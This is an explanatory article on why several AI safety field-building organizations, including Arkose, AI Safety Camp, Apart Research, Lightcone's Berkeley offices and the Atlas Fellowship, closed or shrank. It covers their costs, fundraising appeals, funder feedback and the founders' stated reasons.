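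### Cold emails and a single call

Arkose, which Vael Gates founded and Victoria Brook took over in 2024, mainly looked for people who hadn't thought of applying to anything, whereas MATS chooses among people who apply. Each week, Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people from a database and invited them to book a call. Most of its calls came from emailing researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. About 2.3 percent of the people it emailed responded.

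Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke with 311 professionals, and 179 of the calls came from these emails. Arkose estimated on Manifund that 46 percent of the people it had found by email had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments. The other callers applied through the website or came from places such as MATS and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and they generally knew more already.

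Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average. Arkose explained why AI might cause a catastrophe, described safety research close to the caller's own field, and went through jobs, grants and courses that might suit them. Professors don't necessarily want career coaching, so Arkose often stressed to them that AI safety was a serious field, with papers accepted at top conferences and funding available for research. It also told them about any open grants they could apply for.

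Only 4 percent of callers had a second or third call. Arkose could introduce the others to one of 41 experts with matching research interests. It also followed up with 114 people on goals they had set themselves.

### What the feedback forms can show

Of the callers who filled in a form right after their first call, 78 percent said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52 percent filled it in:

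people who gave feedback = 52% × 311 ≈ 162

people who reported acceleration = 78% × 162 ≈ 126

share of everyone called = 126 ÷ 311 ≈ 41%

So at least 41 percent of callers thought the call had helped. If all 149 people who didn't respond thought so too, the figure would be 88 percent, but people who found the call useless were probably less likely to respond.

Most of the reported acceleration was small. Arkose had held 161 calls by its 2024 update, which broke down answers from 86 people. About 53 expected to gain up to three months, 12 expected to gain three to twelve months, and 3 reported a significant change in trajectory. Arkose considers one to three months a great outcome for a senior researcher such as a professor. That's reasonable if the professor goes on to do years of useful safety research, but the time gained has no value if they never start.

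The forms can't settle that, because people filled them in right after a friendly conversation and were predicting their own behavior. Some would have become involved anyway, since a person who accepts a call from a stranger about AI safety is probably already curious. The forms also can't detect harm, because someone put off the subject by a clumsy email never had a call and so never got a form.

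Arkose sent another short form six months after each call. The answers are better evidence because the form asked what people had done. In its appeal for money, Arkose published a chart of the answers and described them as "a variety of concrete actions". It kept individual successes private to protect people's data, but offered donors summaries of particularly good and bad calls. Showing that the calls led to these actions would still require a comparison with similar researchers who never had a call, and Arkose doesn't seem to have made one.

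Arkose wanted $200,000, on top of the money it had left, to run for another year. It had been holding about 200 calls a year, and at that rate each call would cost at least $1,000. It hoped to hold 300 to 800, which would lower the cost to between $250 and $667 a call. If 3 in 161 calls really changed somebody's trajectory, each such change would cost between $13,000 and $54,000. This estimate is very weak because it depends on three people's forecasts, but it suggests why funders might have found the decision close.

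### Why Arkose chose to close

Arkose had known for some time that it might run short of money. It told candidates in its job advertisement, *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)*, that it was still securing funding for 2025 and beyond. It appealed publicly for money when it had only weeks left. Arkose first titled the appeal as an announcement that it was closing, then changed the title after a reader pointed out that it was still trying to stay open.

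Arkose asked small donors to say how much they could give and promised to collect the money only if the offers added up to the $200,000 it needed to keep going. On its Manifund page, one person expressed interest in pledging $8,000 if Arkose came close to its target. Arkose later withdrew the request.

Arkose said in its closure announcement that it had applied to all the major funders interested in field-building and several minor ones. It could have tried to overhaul its work to appeal to them, but it had little money left and "little to no feedback" on what to change. When a reader asked why funders had refused despite the good survey results, Arkose guessed that they might have worried that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety.

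The complaint is consistent with the earlier appeal, in which Arkose reported that several funders had called it close to their bar. Arkose still didn't know whether they doubted the emails, the calls, the staff or the evidence, and each would need a different remedy. The near misses also brought in no money, because each funder decided separately and none covered part of the cost in the hope that others would add the rest.

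Closing was probably sensible by then. To satisfy funders with a new program, Arkose would have had to design it, run it long enough to get results and then wait months for another decision, which it couldn't do with only weeks of money left. It might have managed with six more months, or with a clear explanation from the first funder that refused.

Arkose planned to keep its website online, including its lists of papers and opportunities and its database of researchers interested in AI safety, but warned that it would update them less often. Brook offered to talk to anyone who wanted to start something similar. Gates had already moved to FAR AI, another AI safety organization, as head of community. It's unclear where Brook and the other staff went, or whether anyone took over the email outreach. One commenter didn't think any other organization was filling Arkose's niche. Researchers who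 already want advice can still get it elsewhere, but most of the people Arkose reached by email didn't know they might want it.

### AI Safety Camp ran on less

AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, was arguably in worse shape than Arkose when it appealed for money. After FTX collapsed, it froze $255,000 in case it had to return money from FTX, and three staff lost a year's salary. The two remaining organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. That edition had 130 participants on 26 projects.

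In January 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that it would not run a tenth edition without funding, because the organizers had used up their own savings. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had offered a total of $7,000 through Manifund, which would return the money unless offers there reached $28,000.

The organizers wanted much more than that. Their normal budget was $313,000, including $185,000 in stipends for participants and project leads. A low-budget version, without stipends, would cost $58,000. With only $28,000, they would help project leads get started over the first two and a half months and then leave them to continue on their own.

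Ellen later confirmed that the appeal had raised barely enough for a budget version of AI Safety Camp's tenth edition and that the team still hadn't received any income for the ninth. The camp scheduled its eleventh edition for January to April 2026. By then Linsefors had gone back to research, and the camp wanted at least $40,000 for future salaries before looking for a third organizer.

In early 2026, two years after warning that it might have run its last camp, AI Safety Camp still had precarious finances and was raising money one edition at a time. It needed up to $126,000 for the basic costs of its twelfth edition. In late January, Ellen's fundraising page, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had a goal of $90,000 and a minimum of $20,000, but had raised nothing with 41 days left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations until the end of March, and up to $50,000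 of the match was still available.

AI Safety Camp had approached fewer funders than Arkose. Ellen said the camp had mostly not applied to Open Philanthropy because Open Philanthropy's grant programs didn't fit, though it had turned down one brief application from the camp in early 2023. He also thought his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies hadn't helped.

### Apart Research shrank

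Apart Research runs weekend research competitions, which it calls hackathons or sprints, and helps the best participants turn their results into papers. Before its funding ended in June 2025, it asked the public for $954,800, enough to employ eight people for a year. That was about 40 percent more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised from all sources in the previous twelve months. The budget included $47,600, or 5 percent, for Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor.

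A donor asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why an established organization like Apart suddenly needed money. Apart's reply, in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025), blamed an unexpected refusal from the LTFF. Apart had done better than it promised with its previous LTFF grant, and the fund manager handling the new application rated it second-highest of all the manager's grants. But the LTFF was short of money, as it had been when AISS was waiting in 2023, and the grant was too large. Open Philanthropy's grants to Apart had stayed small, but it had never withdrawn its support, contrary to what some readers suspected.

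Apart also blamed itself for basing its growth on how quickly its income had risen from 2022 to 2024, a trend that didn't continue in 2025. It said it should have kept track of which funders were short of money and spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London. Money for particular research projects was fairly easy to find, but most of Apart's general funding depended on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it could have good research grants and still be unable to pay for its core work.

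Apart's public appeal on Manifund raised about $135,000, or 14 percent of the full request, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. A new funder, Richard Ngo, gave $100,000 of that from a budget Manifund had given him to distribute. He thought hands-on experiments were probably the best way to draw people into AI safety, and that Apart ran them very well. Three other grantmakers with Manifund budgets gave about $15,000 in total, and everyone else gave roughly $20,000.

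That was less than the $238,700 Apart needed to continue its events and research for three months, so it must have found money elsewhere or cut its costs quickly. It did at least cut costs, and by late 2025 had about four full-time staff instead of the eight in its budget. It had still run five hackathons since June, the largest with more than 1,000 participants, and was asking for $80,000 to $100,000 at a time to hire people for 2026.

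After the campaign, Apart Research said that co-founder Esben Kran had become board chairman and interim chief executive, with the main task of finding a replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organization. By the late 2025 appeal, Apart was calling Kran its previous chief executive. At the end of January 2026, participants in an AI governance hackathon could still win a fast track into Apart's fellowship.

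### How little money is worth having

The three appeals set very different minimums:

| Organization | Smallest sum it put a plan to | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Arkose | $200,000 | A year of calls at its current size |
| AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | $28,000 | Getting the teams started, with little help afterward |
| Apart Research | $120,000 | Keeping the organization going after cutting staff and all programs |

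AI Safety Camp could shrink because its project leads did much of the work, participants met online, and the organizers had already shown they would work unpaid. Arkose mostly provided its employees' time, free of charge. It could have tried to continue with one person, but that person would have had to answer the emails, hold the calls and apply to the same funders again.

Arkose also had fewer people to ask for support. Apart's events had attracted more than 3,500 participants by the time of its appeal, and many wrote public messages about how it had helped them. AI Safety Camp's alumni had spent months in its teams, and some donated when the organizers asked. A typical Arkose caller had spoken to it once, for 37 minutes, which may be enough to help someone but rarely leads them to donate.

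Coordinal Research, which was building software to automate AI safety experiments, received $125,000 from an investor in 2025, on top of $15,000 from two of Manifund's grantmakers. More than half of the investment went on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. In a post about winding down in 2026, its founder argued that grants too small for the work may do more harm than good, because they keep a founder trying without providing enough to succeed.

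In February 2026, the founder was burned out and working alone after two co-founders had left, and decided to stop unless somebody funded the project. Coefficient Giving, which had been discussing the project since December, turned down a $1 million budget in April. By then the founder had mentally moved on. The company still exists and could restart.

Coordinal had other problems besides money. A friend who tried the software couldn't work out how to use it, and AI companies kept building similar features into their own products. The founder's argument fits Coordinal better than AI Safety Camp, because half-built software may be of no use to anyone, while even a cut-down edition of the camp gives newcomers a project and a team.

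### Whether funders owe applicants their reasons

Three organizations complained about funders' feedback, each for a slightly different reason. Arkose didn't know what to change. Coordinal's founder, who was spending $5,000 a month of personal savings, objected to six-month grant cycles with no contact in between. Apart wanted to talk with funders before they decided. In its reply on the forum, it said it usually heard their doubts only after they had refused, when it often had good answers but no chance to give them.

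Apart's request that funders ask applicants questions before deciding is probably the most useful to funders, because the answers could stop them from making mistakes. An explanation after the decision only helps the applicant with the next application. But asking questions takes longer, and Apart thought grantmakers were short of staff.

The workload is a serious objection to explaining every refusal, especially for a fund like the LTFF, whose managers mostly had other jobs. If the fund turned down 500 applications in a year and spent half an hour explaining each refusal, it would need 250 hours, or about a year's work for a manager who gives the fund five hours a week. Applicants would have waited even longer for decisions. Explaining refusals only to organizations with paid staff would take 25 hours if there were 50 of them. That seems worth it when an organization may close or spend another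 year on a plan that no funder wants.

Funders may also have reasons they don't want to put in writing, especially about people. One commenter on AI Safety Camp's announcement thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason to decline, and tried to make the funders' case. The commenter argued that MATS had become more prestigious and would attract the best applicants, and that the camp listed only two papers from 2022 or later. Ellen had also promoted another writer's technical arguments that the commenter considered obviously unsound.

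Linsefors answered that the camp exists for people whom MATS misses or who can't leave their jobs for it, and that it can take many more people because it doesn't depend on a small pool of famous mentors. Linsefors added that the camp's list of papers is a poor measure of its value, which comes mostly from what participants learn. The donor of the €5,000, a former participant working at Apollo Research, doubted they would have become a safety researcher without the camp. They were generally unimpressed by the field's funders and didn't think a refusal was strong evidence against a project.

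The camp had commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. Arb's preliminary estimate was that each new AI safety researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000. The commenter objected that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so counting researchers reveals little about impact. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to Arkose's percentages.

AI Safety Camp received only a brief response from the grantmaker who had evaluated it for both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was too busy to look at it again, but guessed that he wasn't very interested in most of its projects, or in its work on stopping the development of uncontrollable AI. From this, the organizers could at least tell that he disagreed with their choice of projects, which better bookkeeping would not change.

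In a later discussion of the camp's funding, one potential donor wrote that they would have considered covering the shortfall if not for Ellen's views. Ellen argues that advanced AI can't be controlled, and they found his arguments incomprehensible. When Ellen asked for specifics, the potential donor replied that people had already spent many hours giving him feedback. Grantmakers may well prefer to send form letters after a few exchanges like this, because frank criticism doesn't always end the argument.

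When funders don't explain their decisions, other people offer explanations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, closed in 2025. In the discussion of Apart's appeal, one commenter suggested that a major funder, presumably Open Philanthropy, had stopped funding the Center and scared off the others, but admitted that this was unconfirmed. Another replied that several funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the Center and decided against it for their own reasons. The second commenter seems better informed but didn't give those reasons, so a donor deciding whether to fund a similar group would learn little from either comment.

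Manifund's grantmakers publish their reasons for making a grant, as Ngo did for Apart, which helps other donors decide whether to contribute too. There is no similar record of refusals, and a compulsory one would be unkind to applicants who would rather keep a rejection private. A funder could instead send the applicant a sentence or two explaining the refusal, and the applicant could choose whether to share it.

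Coefficient Giving told Coordinal's founder in April 2026 that it had turned the team down because they didn't have enough research experience. About a year earlier, a first round of grant applications had brought in no money. If any of those earlier refusals were for the same reason, hearing it then might have persuaded the founder to find a research partner, publish experimental results sooner or join an existing organization.

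## Why Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices

Arkose wanted to continue but couldn't find the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying for its offices in Berkeley, California. But in early 2023 its leaders no longer wanted to run them. Oliver Habryka had come to suspect that helping the field grow was bad for the world. Ben Pace shared some of those doubts, but mostly thought the team could spend its time better.

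### What the offices cost

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 for people working to prevent human extinction. They came from AI safety, effective altruism and the rationality community, a movement centered on LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason. Lightcone wanted to find out quickly whether anyone would use an office, so it rented furnished rooms from WeWork and had them running within three weeks. Habryka and Pace (2023) estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. About a hundred had more or less permanent access.

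Members didn't pay for their desks. Lightcone spent $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, and valued its own staff's time at about $75,000 a year:

annual cost = 12 × ($70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000) + $75,000 = $1,395,000

The offices cost a little under $1,200 a month for each of the hundred regular users. Two readers publicly calculated a total of $2.22 million a year, but only because they counted the $75,000 of staff time every month.

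In June 2023, Habryka published a breakdown of the previous year's spending that listed $2.25 million for the offices, $855,000 more than the sum above. Part of the difference is rent for a second floor, which Lightcone leased for five or six months in 2022, partly to make room for MATS scholars. Rent doubled during that time, which adds $350,000 to $420,000. The $2.25 million also covers the Lighthouses, where visitors to Berkeley could stay for up to three weeks, and probably furniture and the extra food. Habryka estimated that the offices cost roughly $3 million from opening to closure.

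The founders thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. The extra, roughly $23,000 a month, paid for the option to leave within two months, which for about a year Lightcone often wanted.

Pace didn't think cost had much to do with the closure. That's believable, but Lightcone's money was limited. FTX had paid for much of its spending in 2022, and Habryka thought Lightcone might have to return between $1.5 million and $4 million of that money. By June 2023, Lightcone had cut its budget heavily and was asking the public for funding in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*.

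### Two founders, two arguments

Habryka had justified the offices on the assumption that the existing community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, almost anything that helped its members work faster was valuable, and Lightcone didn't need to judge each member closely. By January 2023 he no longer trusted that assumption. He thought growing the community was too likely to be harmful to justify the effort and money, though he expected that he would probably return to the work one day with new conviction.

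These doubts predated FTX's collapse, which strengthened them. In October 2022, a month before the collapse, Habryka had written a long list of worries for colleagues. He thought people concerned about AI risk had caused a substantial share of the progress toward dangerous AI. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers had helped develop it, and Habryka guessed that it had made AI easier to sell and so attracted a great deal of investment. He also thought that the community had played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that many alignment researchers were mainly trying to make their field look respectable.

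Other items on the list were about Berkeley's social life. Researchers had told Habryka that they thought more clearly after leaving. He worried that the offices had created an inner circle, and regretted giving in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward.

Habryka was suspicious of his own list. He thought some of it came from feeling alienated as his surroundings became more professional, and noted that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. This is a good reason to discount his complaints about status and belonging. It is less relevant to whether a training method sped up investment, which other people can check for themselves.

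Pace's practical objections would have applied even to a healthy community. Lightcone was by then renovating the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought in 2022, and Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices, and ideally half, to know how they were doing. Offices are also hard to experiment with, because people who have moved in expect to be given a desk and otherwise left alone, whereas an organizer can change a workshop's format each time.

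The members had disappointed Pace too. He saw few new projects except between people who had a long history together, and little sign that members expected great things of each other. Exceptions included one member's series of mathematics talks. MATS scholars came for two and a half months, but Pace would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest in a few of the best.

He also disliked his own admission rule. Over the previous year he had mostly let in people in good standing with the community, such as those with money from a major funder, and he increasingly doubted that they were there for ethical reasons or had done great work. In a later comment, Pace said he had wanted to leave mainly because Lightcone could be doing better things, whereas Habryka questioned whether the offices were helping at all. For most of the time, Pace still thought they were worth running.

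### Whether the doubts justified closing

Habryka didn't need to believe that the community was probably harmful. Suppose that each dollar spent on an office does $5 worth of good if the community is good for the world, and $5 worth of harm if it is bad. If *p* is the chance that the community is good, then:

expected value per dollar = 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5

At 95 percent confidence that the community is good, a dollar spent on the office buys $4.50 of good. At 60 percent, it buys $1 and the office just breaks even. So a founder who still thinks the community is more likely good than bad could reasonably close the office, especially if they have another project waiting.

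The example assumes that the office helps everybody equally. If stricter admissions raised the chance that its members do good to 80 percent, each dollar would buy $3 of good, and a smaller office would be worth keeping. A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* raised this objection, asking why it should matter that some people elsewhere in effective altruism were wrong if Lightcone could choose its members. Pace answered that the offices existed to serve the community, and that he didn't get to decide alone who belonged to it. He compared himself to somebody in the marketing department of a company that cheats its customers. The department's work helps the company even if the department is pleasant and well run.

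Pace explains in his answer why he wouldn't run the same offices for fewer people. But Lightcone chose to serve the whole community, and it could have changed that policy. The doubts are therefore a good argument against free offices for everyone in good standing, and a much weaker one against offices in general.

Another reader asked how offices in Berkeley could contribute to a disaster like FTX. Pace described a charismatic person with terrible ethics who gets in because of their good standing, recruits talented members who expect to do good, and then uses them for something corrupt. He thought Sam Bankman-Fried would have been let in if the offices had existed five years earlier and Bankman-Fried had asked. The story is plausible, but such a person could also recruit at a conference or a party. Lightcone also replied that the offices had led people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which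 contributes to harm more directly if those companies are harmful. Lightcone didn't say how many people this was, and it's hard to say how many of them would have gone anyway.

Readers also disagreed about how bad the field was. One guessed that only 10 to 20 percent of it was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka would have put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. A DeepMind researcher objected, listing technical projects, but also defended trying to persuade people as worthwhile. The dispute was partly about whom to count. The share of the field doing useful safety research is much lower if the field includes everyone at Anthropic who makes models more capable than if it includes only people who call themselves safety researchers.

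The most important disagreement may be about how hard it is to make AI safe, and the offices themselves provide almost no evidence on that question. A reader who had become much more optimistic about it thought the community's influence had been massive and positive. If ordinary experiments can solve the problem, training more researchers helps a lot, even if some of their work also makes AI more powerful. If the problem is much harder, their safety work may achieve little while the added capability still does damage.

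The benefits got less attention than the harms. A former MATS scholar thought that being around other researchers at the offices had helped them learn more than three times as fast as they would have somewhere nobody else worked on alignment. That's one person's impression, but it describes a direct effect of the offices, whereas most of Habryka's examples concern events that began elsewhere. When Pace interviewed members shortly before announcing the closure, he also learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

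Somebody else was also likely to replace the offices. One reader understood that the organizations there had raised money for a new space within a few weeks, from Lightcone's funders. If so, closing the offices prevented little of the harm Habryka feared and lost little of the benefit. It mainly changed how Lightcone's staff spent their time, which was Pace's reason for leaving.

Habryka defended his reasoning six months later in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad* (2023), a written conversation with kave, another LessWrong user. He argued that if most of his influence on the world ran through the community, and the community was bad, then his work did harm and he should "just go home". kave replied that the same premises might be a reason to repair the community. kave also doubted that Habryka was strengthening the community indiscriminately, since he could choose what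 to build, whom to recruit and which writing to promote on LessWrong. Habryka agreed that he had some influence, but he did not agree that it would stop the site from supplying AI companies with talented staff.

kave's objection works better for a website than for the offices. Moderators can promote one essay and ignore another every day. Pace had much less control over what people did once they had a desk.

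### Eight weeks to leave

Lightcone had originally planned to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn. After giving up that plan, it took these steps:

1. In the weeks before the announcement, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations with their main office there: FAR, which does AI safety research, AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, and Encultured, an AI company. He also spoke to 13 individuals. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average, or about 12 hours altogether.
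2. On 26 January 2023, Pace announced the closure on the offices' internal chat, with Habryka's reasons. The team invited everyone to discuss it over lunch the next day, and opened one channel for questions about the reasoning and another for members' plans.
3. Pace offered to introduce members to WeWork so that they could rent their own rooms, at $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. He also asked anyone in difficulty to get in touch, and provided an anonymous feedback form.
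4. On 15 March, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, Habryka published the reasons there.
5. On 24 March, the offices closed with a goodbye party.

The interviews seem to have come too late to change the decision, since Pace asked how the closure would affect people and how Lightcone could make it easier for them. They did help with the timing, because Pace concluded from them that eight weeks would let current MATS mentorships finish and give the organizations time to make new plans. AISS's users, by contrast, learned of its pause after the service had been inactive for a while.

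Habryka expected Lightcone to keep about half the furniture for later projects. One Lighthouse had already closed, and the other stayed open for a few more months. Lightcone itself continued, so its core staff still had jobs.

Lightcone's public explanation consisted mostly of internal messages. One reader was startled that a post about closing an office suggested that two whole communities might do more harm than good. A team member replied that they were still working through their views and didn't want to present an official position, but thought it important to share the reasoning soon. Publishing the messages was probably better for members than silence, but outsiders had to work out for themselves which of the many complaints had led Lightcone to close the offices.

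### FAR Labs and the other offices

FAR opened a shared office, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, written about six months later, describes roughly 30 members, most of them from four "anchor" organizations. By December there were about 40, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). This looks like a handover of the offices' role, though there's no sign that Lightcone gave FAR any money or staff.

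FAR Labs was smaller and charged its members dues. The dues were meant to cover daily running costs, and grants to cover programs and visitors. It roughly broke even or made a slight loss. Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 for the space, and Good Ventures later recorded another $1.7 million over three years. The later sum is about $567,000 a year, or 41 percent of the annual cost of the Lightcone Offices at their basic size. The saving to funders may be smaller than it looks, because many members presumably pay their dues out of grants.

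It's unclear where AI Impacts and Encultured went. They may have been among the four anchor organizations, or they may have rented rooms elsewhere. Constellation, another shared office in Berkeley, opened before the closure and still had a visiting fellows program in 2025, but there seems to be no record of how many Lightcone members it took in. FAR Labs gives priority to organizations, so independent researchers, who had less money and nobody to negotiate for them, probably had the hardest time finding a new desk.

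### Lighthaven

Lightcone finished renovating the Rose Garden Inn in 2023 and renamed it Lighthaven. It rents out the seven-building campus for conferences, retreats and training programs. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects that Lightcone considers good for the world.

This is close to what Pace had wanted in January 2023. In his list of reasons for leaving the offices, he imagined something like a continuing festival of workshops and retreats for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven also solves two of his practical problems, since the staff have only one site to look after and can turn offices into bedrooms within days for an event.

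It is less obvious how Lighthaven fits with Habryka's reasons for closing the offices. In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was prioritizing what looked like a more luxurious version of offices it had said might be harmful. The answer was that Lighthaven mostly charges for its use, which makes relations with its users less strange and sycophantic. It also has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, and holds large events for people from neighboring communities. Lightcone had come to regret supporting the community it had invested in, but it had never concluded that meeting in person was unimportant.

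Having so few residents addresses Habryka's worry about helping people indiscriminately, but charging for space addresses it less well. When MATS used the offices, Pace spent a couple of weeks setting up the second floor for the program at no charge. For a later cohort, MATS paid well over $100,000 to use two and a half buildings at the Rose Garden Inn for two months. The fee keeps Lightcone from subsidizing a program it may have doubts about, but if training more researchers does harm, it does the same harm when the program pays for its space.

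Lightcone also continued to move money into the field. By June 2023 it was running a new grant program, Lightspeed Grants, and had built the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses in its grant rounds. Running a grant program was consistent with closing the offices, since grants can be far more selective than free desks, but it left Lightcone little time to reconsider its whole relationship with the community, as it had wanted to do.

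The new venue, a hotel, is harder to leave than the old offices. Lightcone owns it through a company, and *Lighthaven DC*, a study of whether somebody could build a similar campus in Washington, describes an interest-only mortgage from a philanthropist. The lender is Jaan Tallinn, and the debt is about $20 million. In June 2023, Habryka expected to pay $1 million a year in interest and $600,000 for upkeep and supplies, and to earn $1 million in rent. After a first year with a further $700,000 in renovation costs, that would leave a gap of $600,000 a year, less than half the cost of the offices. But if Lightcone lost confidence in the community again, it would have to sell the hotel or find someone to take over the debt, whereas in 2023 it only had to give up rooms at WeWork.

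Habryka said in March 2023 that he might write a longer retrospective on the offices, but he doesn't seem to have published one. In the conversation with kave that September, he called the closing post adequate background but said his thinking had changed a lot since. One researcher who had worked at the offices almost from the start advised anyone opening a similar space to choose people who want to understand how agents work over people who want to reduce the risk from AI. Another reader strongly disagreed, because that would commit the space to one approach to safety research.

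## Why the Atlas Fellowship stopped

Jonas Vollmer closed the Atlas Fellowship, a summer program for high school students, eight months after the Lightcone Offices shut. Vollmer thought his program did good, whereas Habryka had feared that the offices were doing harm. But the program had done less good than Vollmer hoped, and funders seemed unlikely to let it grow. He and some of his staff also expected to achieve more by working on AI safety themselves.

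### Eleven days in Berkeley

Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney von Arx started Atlas in the spring of 2022. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), von Arx offered about 100 students from around the world a free summer program and a $50,000 scholarship each. The founders thought talented teenagers wasted much of their spare time trying to impress universities, and they wanted to free them to work on important problems. Atlas also promised $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted, according to the announcement and its comments.

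Applicants wrote short answers to odd questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music, and the best applicants had video interviews. Those who got in spent 11 days discussing probability, economics, history and the risks of AI. Afterward they could join eight-week projects with other fellows, get help with college applications and ask for seed money.

Atlas ran five programs in 2022, four in Berkeley and one near Oxford, for 111 fellows from 18 countries. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, which summarizes that year's tax filing, counts 106. In 2023 Atlas focused especially on AI and ran three programs for 88 students, according to Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*.

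Atlas was an unusual field-building program. According to the second year's announcement, also titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023), Atlas chose students for their reasoning, intelligence and initiative, not for sharing its values, and didn't design the program to change their career plans. That's a decent way to treat 16-year-olds. But Open Philanthropy was paying to help these students into high-impact careers, and Atlas could succeed by its own standards without producing many AI safety researchers.

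### From $50,000 to $10,000

The scholarship attracted more criticism than the teaching. A rejected applicant with friends among the fellows pointed out that SPARC, a free camp that teaches similar material, had attracted excellent students for years without large scholarships. This critic guessed that a $25,000 scholarship would have brought in 80 to 90 percent of the same applicants, and had heard that many fellows' parents could already pay for college. Another commenter thought so much money might put off the most committed people, or at least fail to select for them.

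Several fellows disagreed. One had a place at Cambridge but might have to turn it down because of the cost. Another could afford college anyway but could now consider a year of unpaid work abroad, which their parents probably would not have funded. Vollmer had polled the fellows, and of the 50 to 60 who answered, 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans, while 7 said their parents were already paying for everything. The critic replied that people have an obvious reason to say yes if they think a poll might lead to more money.

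A third fellow argued that the prize made every serious applicant, including those Atlas rejected, read an essay on AI risk closely and write a counterargument. Another commenter thought that applicants having rich families was a reason to offer more money, because students who don't need money are harder to attract with it. This argument holds only if those students are worth the extra money.

Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023. It doesn't seem to have explained why, but it had lost one of its two main funders when FTX collapsed. The cut was also a rough test of the critic's guess. Atlas had room for up to 100 fellows that year and gave scholarships to 99, so it could fill its places with scholarships a fifth of the size. It doesn't seem to have published a comparison of the two years' applicants, which would be needed to tell whether their quality fell.

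The cut saved less than one might expect. Atlas recorded expenses of $8.11 million for 2022, including scholarships it had promised but not yet paid, and $4.46 million for 2023:

cost per student in 2022 = $8.11 million ÷ 111 ≈ $73,000

cost per student in 2023 = $4.46 million ÷ 88 ≈ $51,000

The scholarship fell by $40,000, but the cost per student fell by only about $22,000. In 2023 Atlas spent $1.13 million on its premises, or almost $13,000 per student, though it earned some of that back by renting out space.

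### The funders

Open Philanthropy made the first grant in March 2022. Good Ventures records it as $5 million, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism, then part of a charity called Effective Ventures. The FTX Future Fund had awarded another $5 million by July, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.8 million more in December 2022, when it was holding back most new grants in this area. Its last grant, in April 2023, was for $2 million, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023).

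About half of the Future Fund's award went back to FTX's creditors. In *Habryka's quick takes*, Habryka pointed to a court filing in which the American branch of Effective Ventures agreed to return everything it had received from FTX in 2022. A commenter who read the filing found that $2.5 million of this was for Atlas. Another commenter wrote that the repayment would not leave Atlas short of money. In *EV updates*, Zachary Robinson of Effective Ventures said the repayment all came from FTX's own money or from donors who had agreed to that use.

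It's unclear what happened to the other $2.5 million. Atlas recorded $13.2 million in contributions from 2022 to 2024, $4.4 million more than Open Philanthropy's three grants, so it also received money from other sources. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* lists $4.1 million from Factor Philanthropy, but not who originally gave it.

### What Vollmer meant by the funding landscape

Vollmer announced the closure in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a letter to fellows, parents and supporters. He had hoped to teach hundreds of students a year, but wrote that the funding landscape had changed and was unlikely to support this.

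That differs from Arkose's situation, where nobody would pay for another year at its existing size. Vollmer didn't say whether Open Philanthropy would have funded a third summer for about 90 students. Atlas would have needed a funder, since it ended 2023 with net assets of about $800,000, roughly two months of that year's spending.

At the 2023 cost per student, expanding to 300 students would have required about $15 million a year, more than Atlas received in total. Even if growth had halved the cost per student, Atlas would have needed $7.6 million a year, almost four times Open Philanthropy's last grant.

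The limit mattered because both Atlas and its main funder treated the first programs partly as an experiment. Open Philanthropy described Atlas's work as developing "large-scale talent search and scholarship programs". An expensive pilot can be worth running for what its organizers learn about running a cheaper, larger version. Once Vollmer no longer expected to build the larger version, only the benefit to each summer's students could justify the program's cost.

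### Evidence on what the program achieved

Vollmer wrote that Atlas had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He mentioned a thorough evaluation of the program's effects, but Atlas doesn't seem to have published it, so outsiders can't tell how far the program fell short of his hopes.

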